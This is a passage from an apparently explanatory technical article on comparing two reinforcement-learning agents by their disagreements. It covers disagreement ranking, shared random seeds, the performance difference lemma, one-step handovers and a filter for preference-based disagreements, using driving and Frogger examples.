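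The 2021 version instead divided each agent's Q-values by the largest absolute value among them. The change matters most for an agent whose Q-values are all high. If they range from 900 to 1,000, a difference of 50 contributes 0.05 under the old rule and 0.5 under the new one.

### Why the ranking does not use single states

Ranking disagreements by the Q-values in the disagreement state itself, without running any branches, would take less computation. The 2021 version describes one such measure, BetTY, short for "Better Than You". It divides an agent's Q-value for an action by the sum of that agent's Q-values over all actions, and calls the result the agent's "confidence" in that action. For each agent, it subtracts the confidence in the other agent's action from the confidence in its own, then adds the two differences.

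In another version of the earlier example, the two cars overtake a slow lorry on opposite sides. One car's normalised values are 0.8 for passing on the left, 0.1 for passing on the right and 0.1 for staying behind. The other car's values for left and right are swapped. Each car's values add up to 1, so they are also its confidences. Each car's confidence in its own action exceeds its confidence in the other's by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so BetTY is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. But ten steps later, both cars are in front of the lorry, in the same lane and at the same speed, so last-state importance is 0. Amitai and Amir use overtaking to explain why they compare trajectories. Each agent may rate the other's action as poor, and both ratings may be wrong.

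Comparing outcomes can also give a high rank to disagreements that a measure based on one state would rank low. A disagreement can look trivial when it happens and still lead the agents to very different states, because they go on making different choices afterwards.

Another problem with BetTY is that the 2021 normalisation allows negative values. Normalised values of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.05 add up to 0.05, which gives the first action a confidence of 10, even though confidence is supposed to be a probability. Min-max normalisation would avoid negative values but would not help with the overtaking example.

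Two routes that lead to the same place count as equal only if both agents get there by the end of the branch. With h = 3, the two cars might still be on opposite sides of the lorry, and the score would be based on their positions mid-manoeuvre. If one route takes a step longer, the outcomes will also differ slightly, but their values will usually be close.

### When the simulator cannot be reset

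Schulman and colleagues point out that you can typically restore a system to a particular state only in simulation. For example, nobody can return a real car and the traffic around it to where they were ten seconds ago.

However, only the branches need a reset. Finding disagreements requires just a collection of states and the two policies. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), for example, compared agents by running every combination of policies for 30 episodes and checking how often their greedy actions agreed in the recorded states. In one game, removing duplicates reduced 2,160,000 states to 170,966. This kept opening positions, which recur in every episode, from getting extra weight. The drawback is that a common situation then counts no more than a rare one.

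If a simulator can't save its state but always responds identically to the same actions, a program can start a new episode and replay the Leader's actions up to the disagreement. Replaying takes longer the later the disagreement occurs. If there is no simulator, Yao and colleagues suggest *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. One of their examples is a fitness app, where the effects of a new workout plan are unknown until someone tries it. They report confidence intervals with these estimates because the data may be scarce. The method estimates an average outcome but can't produce a clip of what the other agent would have done.

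Even with a good simulator, the saved copy of the state has to be complete. If a program saved only what the Frogger agent with restricted vision perceives, it could not restore the cars outside the agent's view. The copy should also include timers and the state of the random-number generator. If an agent has a memory, the program should save and restore that too. Otherwise, after the branch, the Disagreer's memory would include ten steps that never happened in the Leader's run.

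### What the ranking assumes about the agents

DISAGREEMENTS can find differences between any two agents whose actions are available, but it needs values to rank those differences. Amitai and Amir assume that both agents have Q-values, but learned estimates of state values would work equally well, because last-state importance uses only the value of each outcome. If an agent has no values, as with some commercial systems, the researcher has to judge the outcomes by another measure, such as an evaluation reward.

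Amitai and Amir also make both agents act greedily, so that each always takes its top-ranked action. If an agent normally brakes 51% of the time and accelerates 49% of the time in a given state, its greedy version always brakes there, and the clips will never show the acceleration that a passenger would experience nearly half the time. A researcher can instead let the agents sample actions from their usual probabilities, compare those probabilities to find disagreements, and average the outcomes over several runs.

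A more basic difficulty is that the Leader's value for a state estimates what the Leader itself would earn from there. When the formula applies that value to the Disagreer's outcome, half of the score is calculated as if the Leader took over at that point. In the merging example, the fast car might put a fairly high value on a position behind the other vehicle because it would overtake at the next opportunity, but the cautious car, which actually got there, would stay behind.

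Normalised values are still not fully comparable, partly because each agent's range depends on its most extreme Q-values, which may be errors. If the fast car had a single badly learned value of 9,000, its range would grow from 2,000 to 10,000, and its values would count for a fifth as much in every disagreement. In a large world, nobody can compute the true minimum and maximum, so a program has to estimate them from the states visited so far, and a few more episodes may change the estimates. Cutting off the most extreme 1% of values would reduce the influence of errors, but it would also hide the difference between a bad outcome and a disastrous one.

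Rescaling also gives a weak agent's value estimates as much weight as a strong agent's. Suppose the Frogger agent with restricted vision reaches a state where a car is about to hit the frog, while the expert reaches a safe one. If both agents detected the car, each might value the dangerous state at 0.1 and the safe one at 0.8. Summing the two agents' values for each state and taking the difference gives an importance of 1.4. But the agent that misses the car may value both states at 0.8, which lowers the importance to 0.7. The score is then halved in the state that best shows the agent's weakness. Rescaling can't correct this, because the error is in the agent's estimate of the danger. Scoring both outcomes with the same evaluation reward does.

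### Chance events

DISAGREEMENTS runs each branch once. That is enough if the simulator has no randomness, but in most traffic simulations other drivers behave partly at random.

Suppose there are 100 disagreements that make no real difference, and in any ten-step run there is a 5% chance that another driver brakes suddenly, which lowers the total value of the outcome from 1.7 to 0.5. If chance events in the two runs are independent, the braking will affect exactly one run in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases. Nine or ten of the disagreements will typically score 1.2 by chance, and the rest will score 0. All five clips in the summary will come from these high scorers, and each will appear to show one agent making a serious mistake.

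Repeating the runs reduces this problem. In the example, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.37, and averaging 25 runs for each agent lowers it to about 0.07. The program should average the outcomes and then take the absolute difference. If it averaged the absolute differences instead, the result would settle at 0.095 × 1.2 = 0.11, even though the real difference is zero.

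The Leader needs repeated runs too, since the main simulation provides only one. With h = 10, each disagreement then takes 500 steps instead of 10. One compromise is to shortlist disagreements using single runs and repeat the runs only for those, but this may miss some important disagreements that happened to look minor the first time.

Another option, which needs less computation, is to give both runs the same sequence of random numbers. Schulman and colleagues do this for the branches of their vine procedure. In DISAGREEMENTS it can take almost no extra work, because a complete saved copy includes the random-number generator, so the Leader continues with the same sequence that the Disagreer had. In the example above, the other driver would brake in both runs or in neither, and all 100 disagreements would correctly score 0. But the two runs must use the numbers for the same purposes. If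 one car's route brings an extra vehicle into the simulation, every later number may go to a different driver than in the other run. Using a separate sequence for each vehicle avoids this.

How much this helps depends on how similarly the two runs respond to chance. If X and Y are the values of the two outcomes, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Independent random numbers make the covariance zero, so sharing random numbers helps when the covariance is positive. *DC-Ada* (2026), which uses shared random numbers to tune teams of robots, describes positive covariance as typical when one policy is a small variation on the other and their runs stay similar. Disagreement trajectories start from the same state, so sharing should help most when the agents are similar and the branches are short.

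In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) measured the effect of sharing seeds, the numbers that set the random sequence, when comparing government policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlation between the paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. If both policies have about the same variance, a correlation of 0.68 means that one run of each policy with a shared seed gives as precise a comparison as about three runs of each with independent seeds. In one comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 with shared seeds. With independent seeds it was −0.097 to 0.018, too wide to show whether inequality had changed.

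These figures probably overstate the benefit for disagreement trajectories, because DISAGREEMENTS compares agents that are already trained, while Sharma's seeds also controlled how the policies were trained. Sharma suggests that the high correlations arose mainly because training runs with the same seed tended to settle on the same kind of tax system.

Shared random numbers can even increase the variance of the difference between two agents' outcomes. For example, a lorry might move left or right with equal probability while one car tries to pass it on the left and the other on the right. With shared random numbers, the lorry always blocks one car and clears the way for the other. If a blocked car's outcome is worth 0.5 and a clear one's 1.7, the difference is always either 1.2 or -1.2, with a variance of 1.44. With independent random numbers, both cars are blocked or both are clear half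 of the time, so the variance is only 0.72. Sharma gives the same warning about negative correlation. Two cars that disagree may well be on opposite sides of something, so it's worth checking the correlation on a sample of disagreements first.

### What short branches leave out

A branch lasts five steps in Frogger and ten in Highway, but many choices have consequences after the branch ends. If the cautious car lets a gap go by, the next one may not appear for another 30 steps. Last-state importance partly accounts for this, because the value of an outcome is an estimate of everything that follows. The score will reflect the harm if the agents have learned that missing a gap hurts them later, but otherwise only a longer branch will reveal it.

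Longer branches take more compute. They also leave more time for chance events and include more later decisions, so their outcomes are harder to connect with the original disagreement. It makes sense to rank the disagreements with several values of h. If the top five change completely when h goes from 10 to 20, the ranking depends heavily on an arbitrary setting.

Last-state importance also ignores any reward that the agents collect during the branch. A Pac-Man agent might eat a ghost on the third step and end up in a position worth the same as the other agent's. The score would be 0, although the first agent had gained 200 points.

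This omission matters most when a branch ends in a crash. In the merging task, the car loses 1,000 points on impact and the episode ends. No further reward is possible, so the final state normally has a value of zero. But if Q-values range from −1,000 to 1,000 for one car and from −500 to 500 for the other, min-max normalisation turns zero into 0.5 for each. The crash therefore gets a total of 1.0, which is better than the 0.5 for getting stuck behind the other vehicle in the earlier example. A neural network that has never learned values for finished episodes might produce some other number.

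One repair is to add the rewards from the branch to the value of its last state:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰV(outcome)

Here the rewards and the final value must be on the same scale, so the normalised sum of two agents' values can't be used as the final value. If a run ends early, the rewards stop there and the final value is zero. The crash then lowers the total by 1,000 points, less a small discount for the steps before it.

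## How much of a performance gap do the disagreements explain?

Last-state importance ranks disagreements, but its scores do not add up to the difference between two agents' average returns. The *performance difference lemma* is a formula for that difference, with a separate term for each disagreement state. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* to analyse a new training method.

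### The lemma

Let agent 1 be the Leader and agent 2 the Disagreer. V₂(s) and Q₂(s, a) are agent 2's state value and Q-value, except that here they are true average returns under a single evaluation reward, not the agent's own estimates. The *advantage* of an action is

A₂(s, a) = Q₂(s, a) − V₂(s)

It is negative if a is worse than what agent 2 would normally do. If J₁ and J₂ are the two agents' average returns from the same starting states, the lemma is

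J₁ − J₂ = E₁[A₂(s₀, a₀) + γA₂(s₁, a₁) + γ²A₂(s₂, a₂) + …]

where E₁ is an average over episodes that agent 1 drives. The states and actions are therefore agent 1's, and the values are agent 2's. (Kakade and Langford scale all values by 1 − γ, so their version has an extra factor.)

The proof is short. Take an episode that agent 1 drives, and add up the following quantity over all its steps:

γᵗ[rₜ + γV₂(sₜ₊₁) − V₂(sₜ)]

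The V₂ terms after the first each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the episode's return minus V₂(s₀), which averages to J₁ − J₂. Given sₜ and aₜ, the average of rₜ + γV₂(sₜ₊₁) is Q₂(sₜ, aₜ), so each bracket averages to an advantage.

Now suppose each agent has one definite action in each state. Where the agents agree, agent 1 does exactly what agent 2 would have done, and the advantage is zero. Only the disagreement states remain:

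J₁ − J₂ = Σ d₁(s) · A₂(s, π₁(s)), summed over s in D

Here d₁(s) is the average number of times per episode that agent 1 visits s, with later visits discounted. The disagreement states account for the whole gap, and each state's contribution depends on how often agent 1 visits it and how much the choice of action there changes the return.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for agents that choose actions at random. The term for each state is the difference between the agents' action probabilities, multiplied by Q₂ and summed over actions. It is zero wherever the probabilities match.

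If the agents trained on different rewards, the researcher has to choose an evaluation reward before measuring the gap. A different choice can change the size of the gap and even its sign.

### Two drivers and a junction

Suppose two drivers disagree about 20 lane choices in every episode, none of which makes any difference. They also disagree at one junction, which they reach in 10% of episodes and where the worse driver loses 50 points. Without discounting, the gap breaks down like this:

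| Disagreement | Times per episode | Cost each time | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane choice | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Junction | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |

In 1,000 episodes, the search finds about 20,000 disagreements about lanes and 100 about the junction. The junction disagreements, about 0.5% of the total, account for the whole 5-point gap. Five clips picked at random would miss the junction about 97.5% of the time. Retraining the drivers to agree on every lane would remove 99.5% of the disagreements but leave the gap at 5 points.

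The number of disagreements puts an upper limit on the performance gap. If no disagreement lowers the score by more than 50 points, 20.1 disagreements per episode can't produce a gap of more than 1,005 points. That limit isn't much use when the actual gap is 5 points.

The terms can also cancel out. If the driver who does worse at the junction gains 25 points at a roundabout that comes up in 20% of episodes, the two drivers have equal average returns. Each disagreement still affects returns in the episodes where it occurs, but its share of the gap is undefined because the gap is zero. It therefore makes sense to report the positive and negative terms separately.

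Rare states also need many episodes. Amitai and Amir's ten episodes for each Leader would miss a junction of this kind 35% of the time. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that knowing how much each disagreement changes the reward isn't enough to pick the better agent. In its example, two agents make the same first move, which leads to one rare state with probability 2ε and to another with probability ε. One agent earns a point in the first state and the other earns a point in the second. Someone who knew all the rewards would still have to find out which state is more common. With ε = 0.01, the paper's lower bound for picking the better agent with 95% confidence is about 210 samples.

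The proposed remedy is to learn how often one reference agent reaches each state and then estimate only how the other agents differ from it. In the example, the main term in the number of samples needed then grows in proportion to 1/ε, compared with at least 1/ε² for the earlier method, which means far fewer samples at ε = 0.01.

### Handing over after one step

In DISAGREEMENTS, each agent keeps following its own policy after the disagreement, so the outcomes reflect later disagreements too. Suppose all 20 lane choices come before the junction, and a researcher runs both drivers to the end of the episode from every disagreement. At each lane choice, the worse driver has a 10% chance of reaching the junction and losing 50 points there, so the lane choice appears to lose 5 points. Adding these losses to the junction's own 5 points gives 20 × 5 + 5 = 105 points, 21 times the real gap.

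To isolate one disagreement, the program can let the Leader take a single step and then hand over to the Disagreer:

1. Save the simulator at the disagreement state.
2. Take the Leader's action, then let the Disagreer drive to the end of the episode.
3. Restore the simulator and let the Disagreer drive from the same state, starting with its own action.
4. Repeat both runs if there is any randomness, and subtract the average returns.

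The result is an estimate of A₂(s, π₁(s)), the advantage term in the lemma. At a lane choice, the difference is now zero because the same driver goes through the junction in both runs. At the junction, the difference is 50 points. DISAGREEMENTS already produces the start of the run in step 3, so most of the extra computation is in step 2, plus longer runs.

Kakade and Langford also estimate advantages by simulation. Their program stops at a state, takes any of the available actions at random, lets the original agent continue, and weights the result to correct for the random choice. The number of runs it needs grows with the square of the number of actions. When two deterministic agents disagree, it is enough to sample the two actions they choose.

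The usual rollouts are still better for showing people what the agents do. In real life, neither agent would give up control of the car after one step, and a passenger will experience the whole sequence.

### Who drives and who takes over

The lemma uses states from one agent and values from the other. Swapping the two agents gives the same total but can divide it differently among the disagreements.

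For example, a careful driver takes the first of two motorway exits. If they missed it, they would take the second and lose nothing. A distracted driver misses both and loses 30 points on the detour. The table shows how much better the careful driver's action is at each exit, depending on which driver reaches it and which driver continues after that action.

| Drives to the exits | Continues afterwards | First exit | Second exit | Total |
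|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | Careful | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Careful | Distracted | 30 | Not reached | 30 |
| Careful | Careful | 0 | Not reached | 0 |
| Distracted | Distracted | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The first two rows follow the lemma and give the right total. The first row puts the whole loss at the second exit, which was the last chance to avoid the detour. The second row puts it at the first exit, because a driver who is going to miss the second exit needs to take the first. Both attributions are reasonable, so anyone who claims that one disagreement "explains the gap" should say which agent drove and which took over.

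Someone with many recordings of the careful driver could easily make the mistake in the third row, by testing the other driver's actions one at a time in those recordings and concluding that the two drivers are equally good. Kakade and Langford call this problem a "measure mismatch". Small advantages in the states that one agent visits do not guarantee small advantages in the states that a better agent visits. In one of their examples, the states form a row with a goal at the right-hand end, and two of the three actions move the agent left. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. A comparison based on that agent's states and values would show almost no difference between left and right, although an agent that always went right would reach the goal quickly.

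The mismatch is less serious when the agents are very similar. Kakade and Langford consider an agent that follows a new policy with small probability α and its old policy otherwise. The states the old agent visits then give an estimate of the change in return with an error of order α², so halving α cuts the error to about a quarter.

The handover also tends to place the loss at the last moment when the Disagreer could still recover. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the video game Pong to illustrate states where the choice hardly matters. While the ball is far away, a paddle that moves the wrong way has time to come back. Suppose the Leader moves away from the ball ten times in a row, and the Disagreer could still save the point after the seventh move but not after the eighth. The handover then assigns the whole loss to the eighth move and none to the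 first seven, even though the Leader made the same mistake each time.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* instead measures how much return an agent loses on average if random actions replace its own for n steps. If n is large enough, this gives some warning before the eighth move. But a second agent's mistakes are usually more consistent than random actions.

### Why counting disagreements is misleading

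Agents in training often disagree with their own earlier versions. In 2022, Schaul and colleagues found that on Atari games, each update changed the agent's action in about 10% of states. At that rate, the ten million updates of a typical training run add up to about a million changes per state. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

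They explain why scores can stay similar when policies change so much by using the idea of a *null space*, the set of policies that have the same value as a given policy in every state. This set can be large. For example, a game character may be unable to steer while falling, so the choice of action then has no effect. By the lemma, a policy in the null space can disagree with the original any number of times, because each disagreement contributes zero to the performance gap.

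Frequent changes can still affect training. The later paper *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* describes a cycle in which unintended changes to an agent's values alter its policy, the altered policy distorts the next update to the values, and so on. Its remedy, CHAIN, penalises changes in the network's output on a separate batch of states. This reduced the changes and improved learning, including for agents that learn a policy directly. Schaul and colleagues had found that the changes could also help by making an agent try more things. When they removed random exploration and made the agent act on an older, more stable copy of its network, performance collapsed in most games. So a switch that makes no difference to performance when two finished agents are compared may still have helped or harmed them during learning.

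In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) studied how many of a single agent's decisions matter. They replaced some of the decisions with a simple default, repeating the previous action. They ran many episodes, each with a different random set of replacements, and marked each episode as a success or a failure. They then used formulas from software debugging to rank the states by how strongly the agent's own decisions there were associated with success. Finally, they kept the agent's decisions only in the top-ranked states and used the default everywhere else.

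In CartPole, the agent got back to 90% of its original reward with its own decisions in 31% of the states, which came to 22% of the steps. A random ranking needed 65% of the states and 69% of the steps. The results for Atari look less impressive by steps than by states:

| Task | States with original decisions | Steps with original decisions |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 22% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% |
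| Breakout | 10% | 54% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 93% |
| Atlantis | 50% | 99% |

In 13 of the 23 Atari games, the simplified agent still needed the original policy for at least 84% of the steps, and in six others it never reached the 90% mark. Pouget and colleagues partly attribute this to the huge number of states, many of which never came up while they were making the ranking. A better ranking might therefore need fewer of the original policy's decisions. But the results don't support a general rule that most choices are unimportant.

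Pouget and colleagues also compared a strong and a weak CartPole agent and found that the agents chose the same action 80% of the time in the top 10% of states. They conclude that the difference between the agents lies mostly in the lower-ranked states. That may be right, but the agreement rate isn't enough to show it. The disagreements in the other 20% of cases could account for most of the gap, as the junction does for the two drivers, if they greatly reduce the weak agent's reward.

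A more recent paper, *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the one-step handover. It studied language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. In each of 294 states from 70 tasks, it sampled several alternative actions from the agent, then let the agent finish with its most likely choices. In over half of the states, the choice of action had almost no effect on the final reward. In about 10%, the reward had a standard deviation above 0.4. For a reward of 0 or 1, that means the less common result came up more than 20% of the time.

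Shen and colleagues then trained agents only on the actions that seemed to matter. To find the states where those actions occurred, they used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, which takes less computation to measure. The agents answered more accurately than agents trained with a standard method, and the training used 72% fewer actions. This is good evidence that many steps can be left out of training, but weaker evidence about how to compare two agents. The test covers only actions that the first agent might have taken, and a second agent could choose one that never appeared in the samples.

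A simple way to filter disagreements is to keep only those where both agents' Q-values indicate that the choice matters. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) describes such a rule for education. It counts a decision as critical if two policies make opposite choices and each policy's Q-values for the two options differ by more than a threshold, set at the median difference in the training data. The rule would remove most of the lane choices. But it would also remove the junction if the worse driver's Q-values there were nearly equal, which is quite likely if the driver loses points because it hasn't learned that the junction is dangerous. The handover measures the lost points by simulation, so it doesn't depend on either agent having learned about the danger.

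### Harmless disagreements in another environment

A disagreement's effect on the performance gap depends on the environment as well as on the agents. Suppose the two drivers move to a town with roadworks without changing how they drive, and the worse driver loses 2 points on each of the 20 lane choices. The gap grows from 5 points to 45, and the lane choices now account for 40 of the 45. If the roadworks are in the other lanes, the driver who used to be better loses the 40 points instead and ends up 35 behind.

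Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove that a disagreement in any single state can explain the whole performance gap between two deterministic policies. They choose one state where the policies take different actions and construct a world in which every action in every other state leads to a uniformly random next state. In the chosen state, the first policy's action always leads to the highest-reward state, while the second policy's action leads to a random one. The first policy therefore earns more, only because of that action. In a world with ten states, where the chosen state is not the highest-reward state, the first agent would spend about 18% of its time in the highest-reward state in the long run, against 10% for the second.

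They also show that if a world's transition probabilities are drawn at random, there is zero probability that two different policies earn exactly the same in it. Each deterministic policy is the single best one in an equal share of worlds, because swapping the effects of the actions on which two policies differ turns any world that favours one into a world that favours the other. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 such policies, and each is best in 1/1,024 of the worlds.

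In these results, "not exactly the same" includes differences far too small to notice. The random worlds are also unlike most simulators, in which steering during a fall has exactly no effect because a programmer wrote it that way. The proofs cover only agents that see the full state and have no memory. In practice, a disagreement that has no effect on performance in one simulator may have an effect in another. Before discarding the lane disagreements, a researcher who expects roadworks can add them to the simulator, rerun the drivers to see how often each disagreement comes up, and repeat the handovers.

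## Is a disagreement a difference in ability or in preference?

A one-step handover measures how many points a disagreement gains or loses under a chosen evaluation reward. It doesn't show whether the agent's own training rewarded those points. If a cautious car loses 30 points of progress by hanging back, that may be a mistake, or it may be what its reward function encouraged. In December 2021, Gajcin and colleagues proposed a way to identify preference-based disagreements using only the two agents' Q-values, without an evaluation reward.

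### Three conditions

They collect disagreements much as DISAGREEMENTS does, with branches of k steps, but don't swap the agents' roles. They reason that two competent agents with different preferences should rate a state's potential about equally and rate the states they end up in about equally, but each should strongly prefer its own route.

The first condition is that both agents are confident. The softmax function turns an agent's Q-values into positive shares that add up to 1:

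softmax(Q)ᵢ = exp(Qᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ)

The largest share serves as the agent's confidence in its chosen action, and the average for agents A and B must exceed a threshold α:

½ [max softmax(Q_A(s)) + max softmax(Q_B(s))] > α

The other two conditions compare state values, after rescaling each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. The agents must value the disagreement state s alike, and each must value its own outcome (o_A or o_B) about as highly as the other agent values its own:

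|V_A(s) − V_B(s)| < β

|V_A(o_A) − V_B(o_B)| < γ

Gajcin and colleagues recommend setting α to at least 0.8 and both β and γ to at most 0.1. Their experiment used α = 0.8, β = γ = 0.1 and k = 10.

Suppose two confident cars reach a gap in the traffic, which the fast car values at 0.85 and the cautious car at 0.80. Ten steps later, the fast car is in front of the other vehicle and values its position at 0.92, while the cautious car is behind that vehicle and values its position at 0.88. The two cars' values differ by 0.05 at the gap and by 0.04 ten steps later, so the disagreement counts as preference-based. If the cautious car had ended up in a position it valued at 0.5, the third condition would fail, and Gajcin and colleagues would attribute the disagreement to inferior ability.

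The method filters for differences in preference. A disagreement that fails the filter may come from a difference in ability, but it may also be a near-tie decided by chance or a preference that the thresholds missed.

### Turning outcomes into statements

The next step describes what each agent prefers. For each feature of the state, such as speed or heading, the program collects the values in agent A's outcomes and in agent B's. It then runs a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between matched values is larger than chance would normally produce. The program writes a sentence that includes every feature with a p-value below 0.05. When Gajcin and colleagues compared a safety-oriented car with a more aggressive one, the sentence listed the safety-oriented car's preferences as smaller values of x, y, heading and speed, and a larger steering angle.

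The lower speed and lower y (the position along the road) fit a car that hangs back. The rest is hard to use without knowing how the simulator defines its axes. The sentence also gives no amounts, so a car that drives 0.1 units slower gets the same description as one that drives 5 units slower.

An agent may not prefer the states it reaches after a disagreement. For example, a car that merges later will have a different heading ten steps after the disagreement, even if its reward function puts no value on that heading. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) acknowledges that contrastive methods mostly compare the states that agents reach, and suggests adding goals and objectives. One way to do that is reward decomposition, which Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) combined with clips of alternative actions. *TREX* (2026) still describes methods for explaining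 agents with several objectives as scarce, and links trade-offs between objectives to recurring patterns in an agent's behaviour.

### The lane-merging experiment

The reward function in the merging task has five terms besides the large rewards and penalties for merging, crashing and leaving the road. Each runs from 0 to 1 and has its own weight:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Distance from the target lane | 5 |
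| Closeness to the other car | 10 |
| Change from the initial speed | 20 |
| Change from the initial heading | 50 |
| Progress along the road | p |

The printed formula adds the weighted terms. Taken literally, it would reward the car for staying out of its lane and close to the other vehicle, so the first four terms are presumably penalties whose minus signs are missing.

The baseline car had p = 0 and trained for 100,000 steps. For each p from 0 to 4, Gajcin and colleagues trained two more cars for 100,000 steps and a third for only 10,000. They then compared one of the fully trained cars with the baseline, with its twin, and with the undertrained car, over 1,000 episodes each. The paper gives no results for p = 0. The table shows preference-based disagreements out of all disagreements:

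| p | Against the baseline | Against the twin | Against the undertrained car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The cars' behaviour supports the first column. The car with p = 1 merged behind the other vehicle, as the baseline did, and its average speed was below its starting speed. The cars with p = 2, 3 and 4 all merged in front. Of the twelve pairs, the filter therefore found preferences only in the three with different strategies.

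The counts are harder to interpret. All three of the more aggressive cars merged in front, yet the preference-based share rises from 7% to 34%. Each weight has only one pair, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise comes from the reward and how much from chance in training.

Five of the twelve totals are within six of a multiple of 1,000, which suggests that some pairs had the same two or three disagreements in nearly every episode. That would make sense if the starting positions hardly varied, because the other vehicle always drives straight at a constant speed. The 18,451 disagreements behind the eight zeros in the last two columns might then come from only about twenty distinct situations. The t-tests would also be less reliable, since a thousand near-copies of one drive can make a chance difference look highly significant.

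### What counts as confident

The effect of the confidence threshold depends on the scale of the Q-values. If they run from 0 to 1, as they do in the other two conditions, the most decisive agent gives its best action a value of 1 and the other four a value of 0. Its softmax confidence is then e/(e + 4), or about 0.405, so no disagreement could pass a threshold of 0.8. The experiment accepted 1,325 disagreements, so the softmax must have used raw Q-values or some other scale.

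With raw values, the test is very easy to pass. If the other four actions are tied, a gap of 2.8 points is enough for a confidence of 0.8, and that gap is small in a task where a merge earns 1,000 points and a crash loses 1,000. In the earlier open-lane example, the fast car rated speeding up at 510 and changing nothing at 490. Its confidence would exceed 0.999999, even though it expected to lose only 20 points by changing nothing.

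Dividing every reward by 1,000 would leave the car's choices unchanged, because its Q-values would stay in the same order. But its confidence in the open lane would fall below 0.35. Rescaling the rewards could therefore change whether the same disagreement between the two cars passes the filter.

Averaging the two agents' confidences causes a further problem. If one car's confidence is 1 and the other's is 0.62, the average of 0.81 passes the test. But when only two actions are in contention, a confidence of 0.62 corresponds to an action gap of half a point, which is not a strong preference. It would be better to test each agent separately and measure its action gap as a share of its own range of Q-values.

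### Why did the other pairs score zero?

Surprisingly, no disagreement between twins met all three conditions. Two competent cars with the same reward function should value states alike, so their disagreements should easily meet the second and third conditions. Raw Q-values also make the confidence condition easy to meet. The paper doesn't report how many disagreements each condition removed.

One possible explanation is that the twins' value estimates differed by chance. Hussing and colleagues measured such differences in 18 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs for each. Each agent had two networks that estimated Q-values separately. The more those networks disagreed early in training, the more the Q-values later differed between runs, with an R² of 0.77 across the tasks. If such chance differences removed the twins' disagreements, the filter's result was right for the wrong reason,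 and the filter would remove disagreements that reflect real preferences just as readily. A researcher could check this by measuring how much value estimates typically differ between agents with the same reward, then setting β and γ above that amount.

Rescaling can also make two agents' values for a state differ when the original values were the same. Suppose both cars value a state at 800 points. If one car's Q-values run from −1,000 to 1,000 and the other's from −1,000 to 1,400, the rescaled values are 0.90 and 0.75. The difference of 0.15 is above β, so the disagreement fails the second condition.

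The undertrained cars might have failed because they were unsure, or because they put low values on the states they reached. The distinction matters because some weak agents are confident and put high values on the states they reach. For example, the Frogger agent with restricted vision may still value its position at 0.8 when a car is about to hit the frog. If an expert also values its own, safe outcome at 0.8, and both agents were confident and valued the disagreement state alike, all three conditions hold, and the filter classifies a difference in vision as a difference in preference.

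### Disagreements with known causes

In every undertrained pair, both cars had the same reward function, so the experiment never compared, for example, a fully trained cautious car with a barely trained fast one. Someone choosing between products could easily face a pair that differs in both training and reward function.

The results also don't show whether the filter sorts individual disagreements correctly. Gajcin and colleagues knew how each pair of cars had trained, but not what caused any single disagreement. Some of the 927 disagreements that the filter kept for one pair could be errors by one of the cars, and some of the 1,829 it removed could be differences in preference. A stricter test would set the causes in advance. For example, researchers could train a fast car on roads without narrow gaps. Its disagreements with a cautious car in narrow gaps would then come largely from inexperience,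 and those elsewhere mainly from its reward function.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test in a small grid world where the cause of each failure was known. In some runs, the agent walked competently to where the goal had been during training, although the goal had moved. In others, it had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. For each run, the researchers computed how probable the path was if the agent was heading to some square on the grid, and if it was following an arbitrary rule with no goal. From these, they calculated the probability that the run was goal-directed, which was 0.9999 for the agent that walked to the wrong place and 0.07 for the one that got stuck.

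This approach distinguishes a different goal from a lack of ability without using the agent's value estimates, but it requires a list of possible goals and a probability for each. Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. For the merging task, the list could be short. A researcher might ask whether a car's path is likely for a competent driver with some progress weight from 0 to 4.

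Gajcin and colleagues had planned to have a program learn the three thresholds and to extend the method to more than two policies. But the doctoral research behind the method moved on to the changes to a state that would make an agent act differently (Gajcin, 2023, *Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents*).

### One conflict, two measures

The filter and the ranking that Amitai and Amir use can lead to opposite conclusions about the same disagreement. Last-state importance adds up both agents' values for each outcome and takes the difference between the two sums, whereas the filter's third condition compares each agent's value for its own outcome. In the table, the fast car ends up in front of the other vehicle and the cautious car ends up behind it. All values are invented and rescaled.

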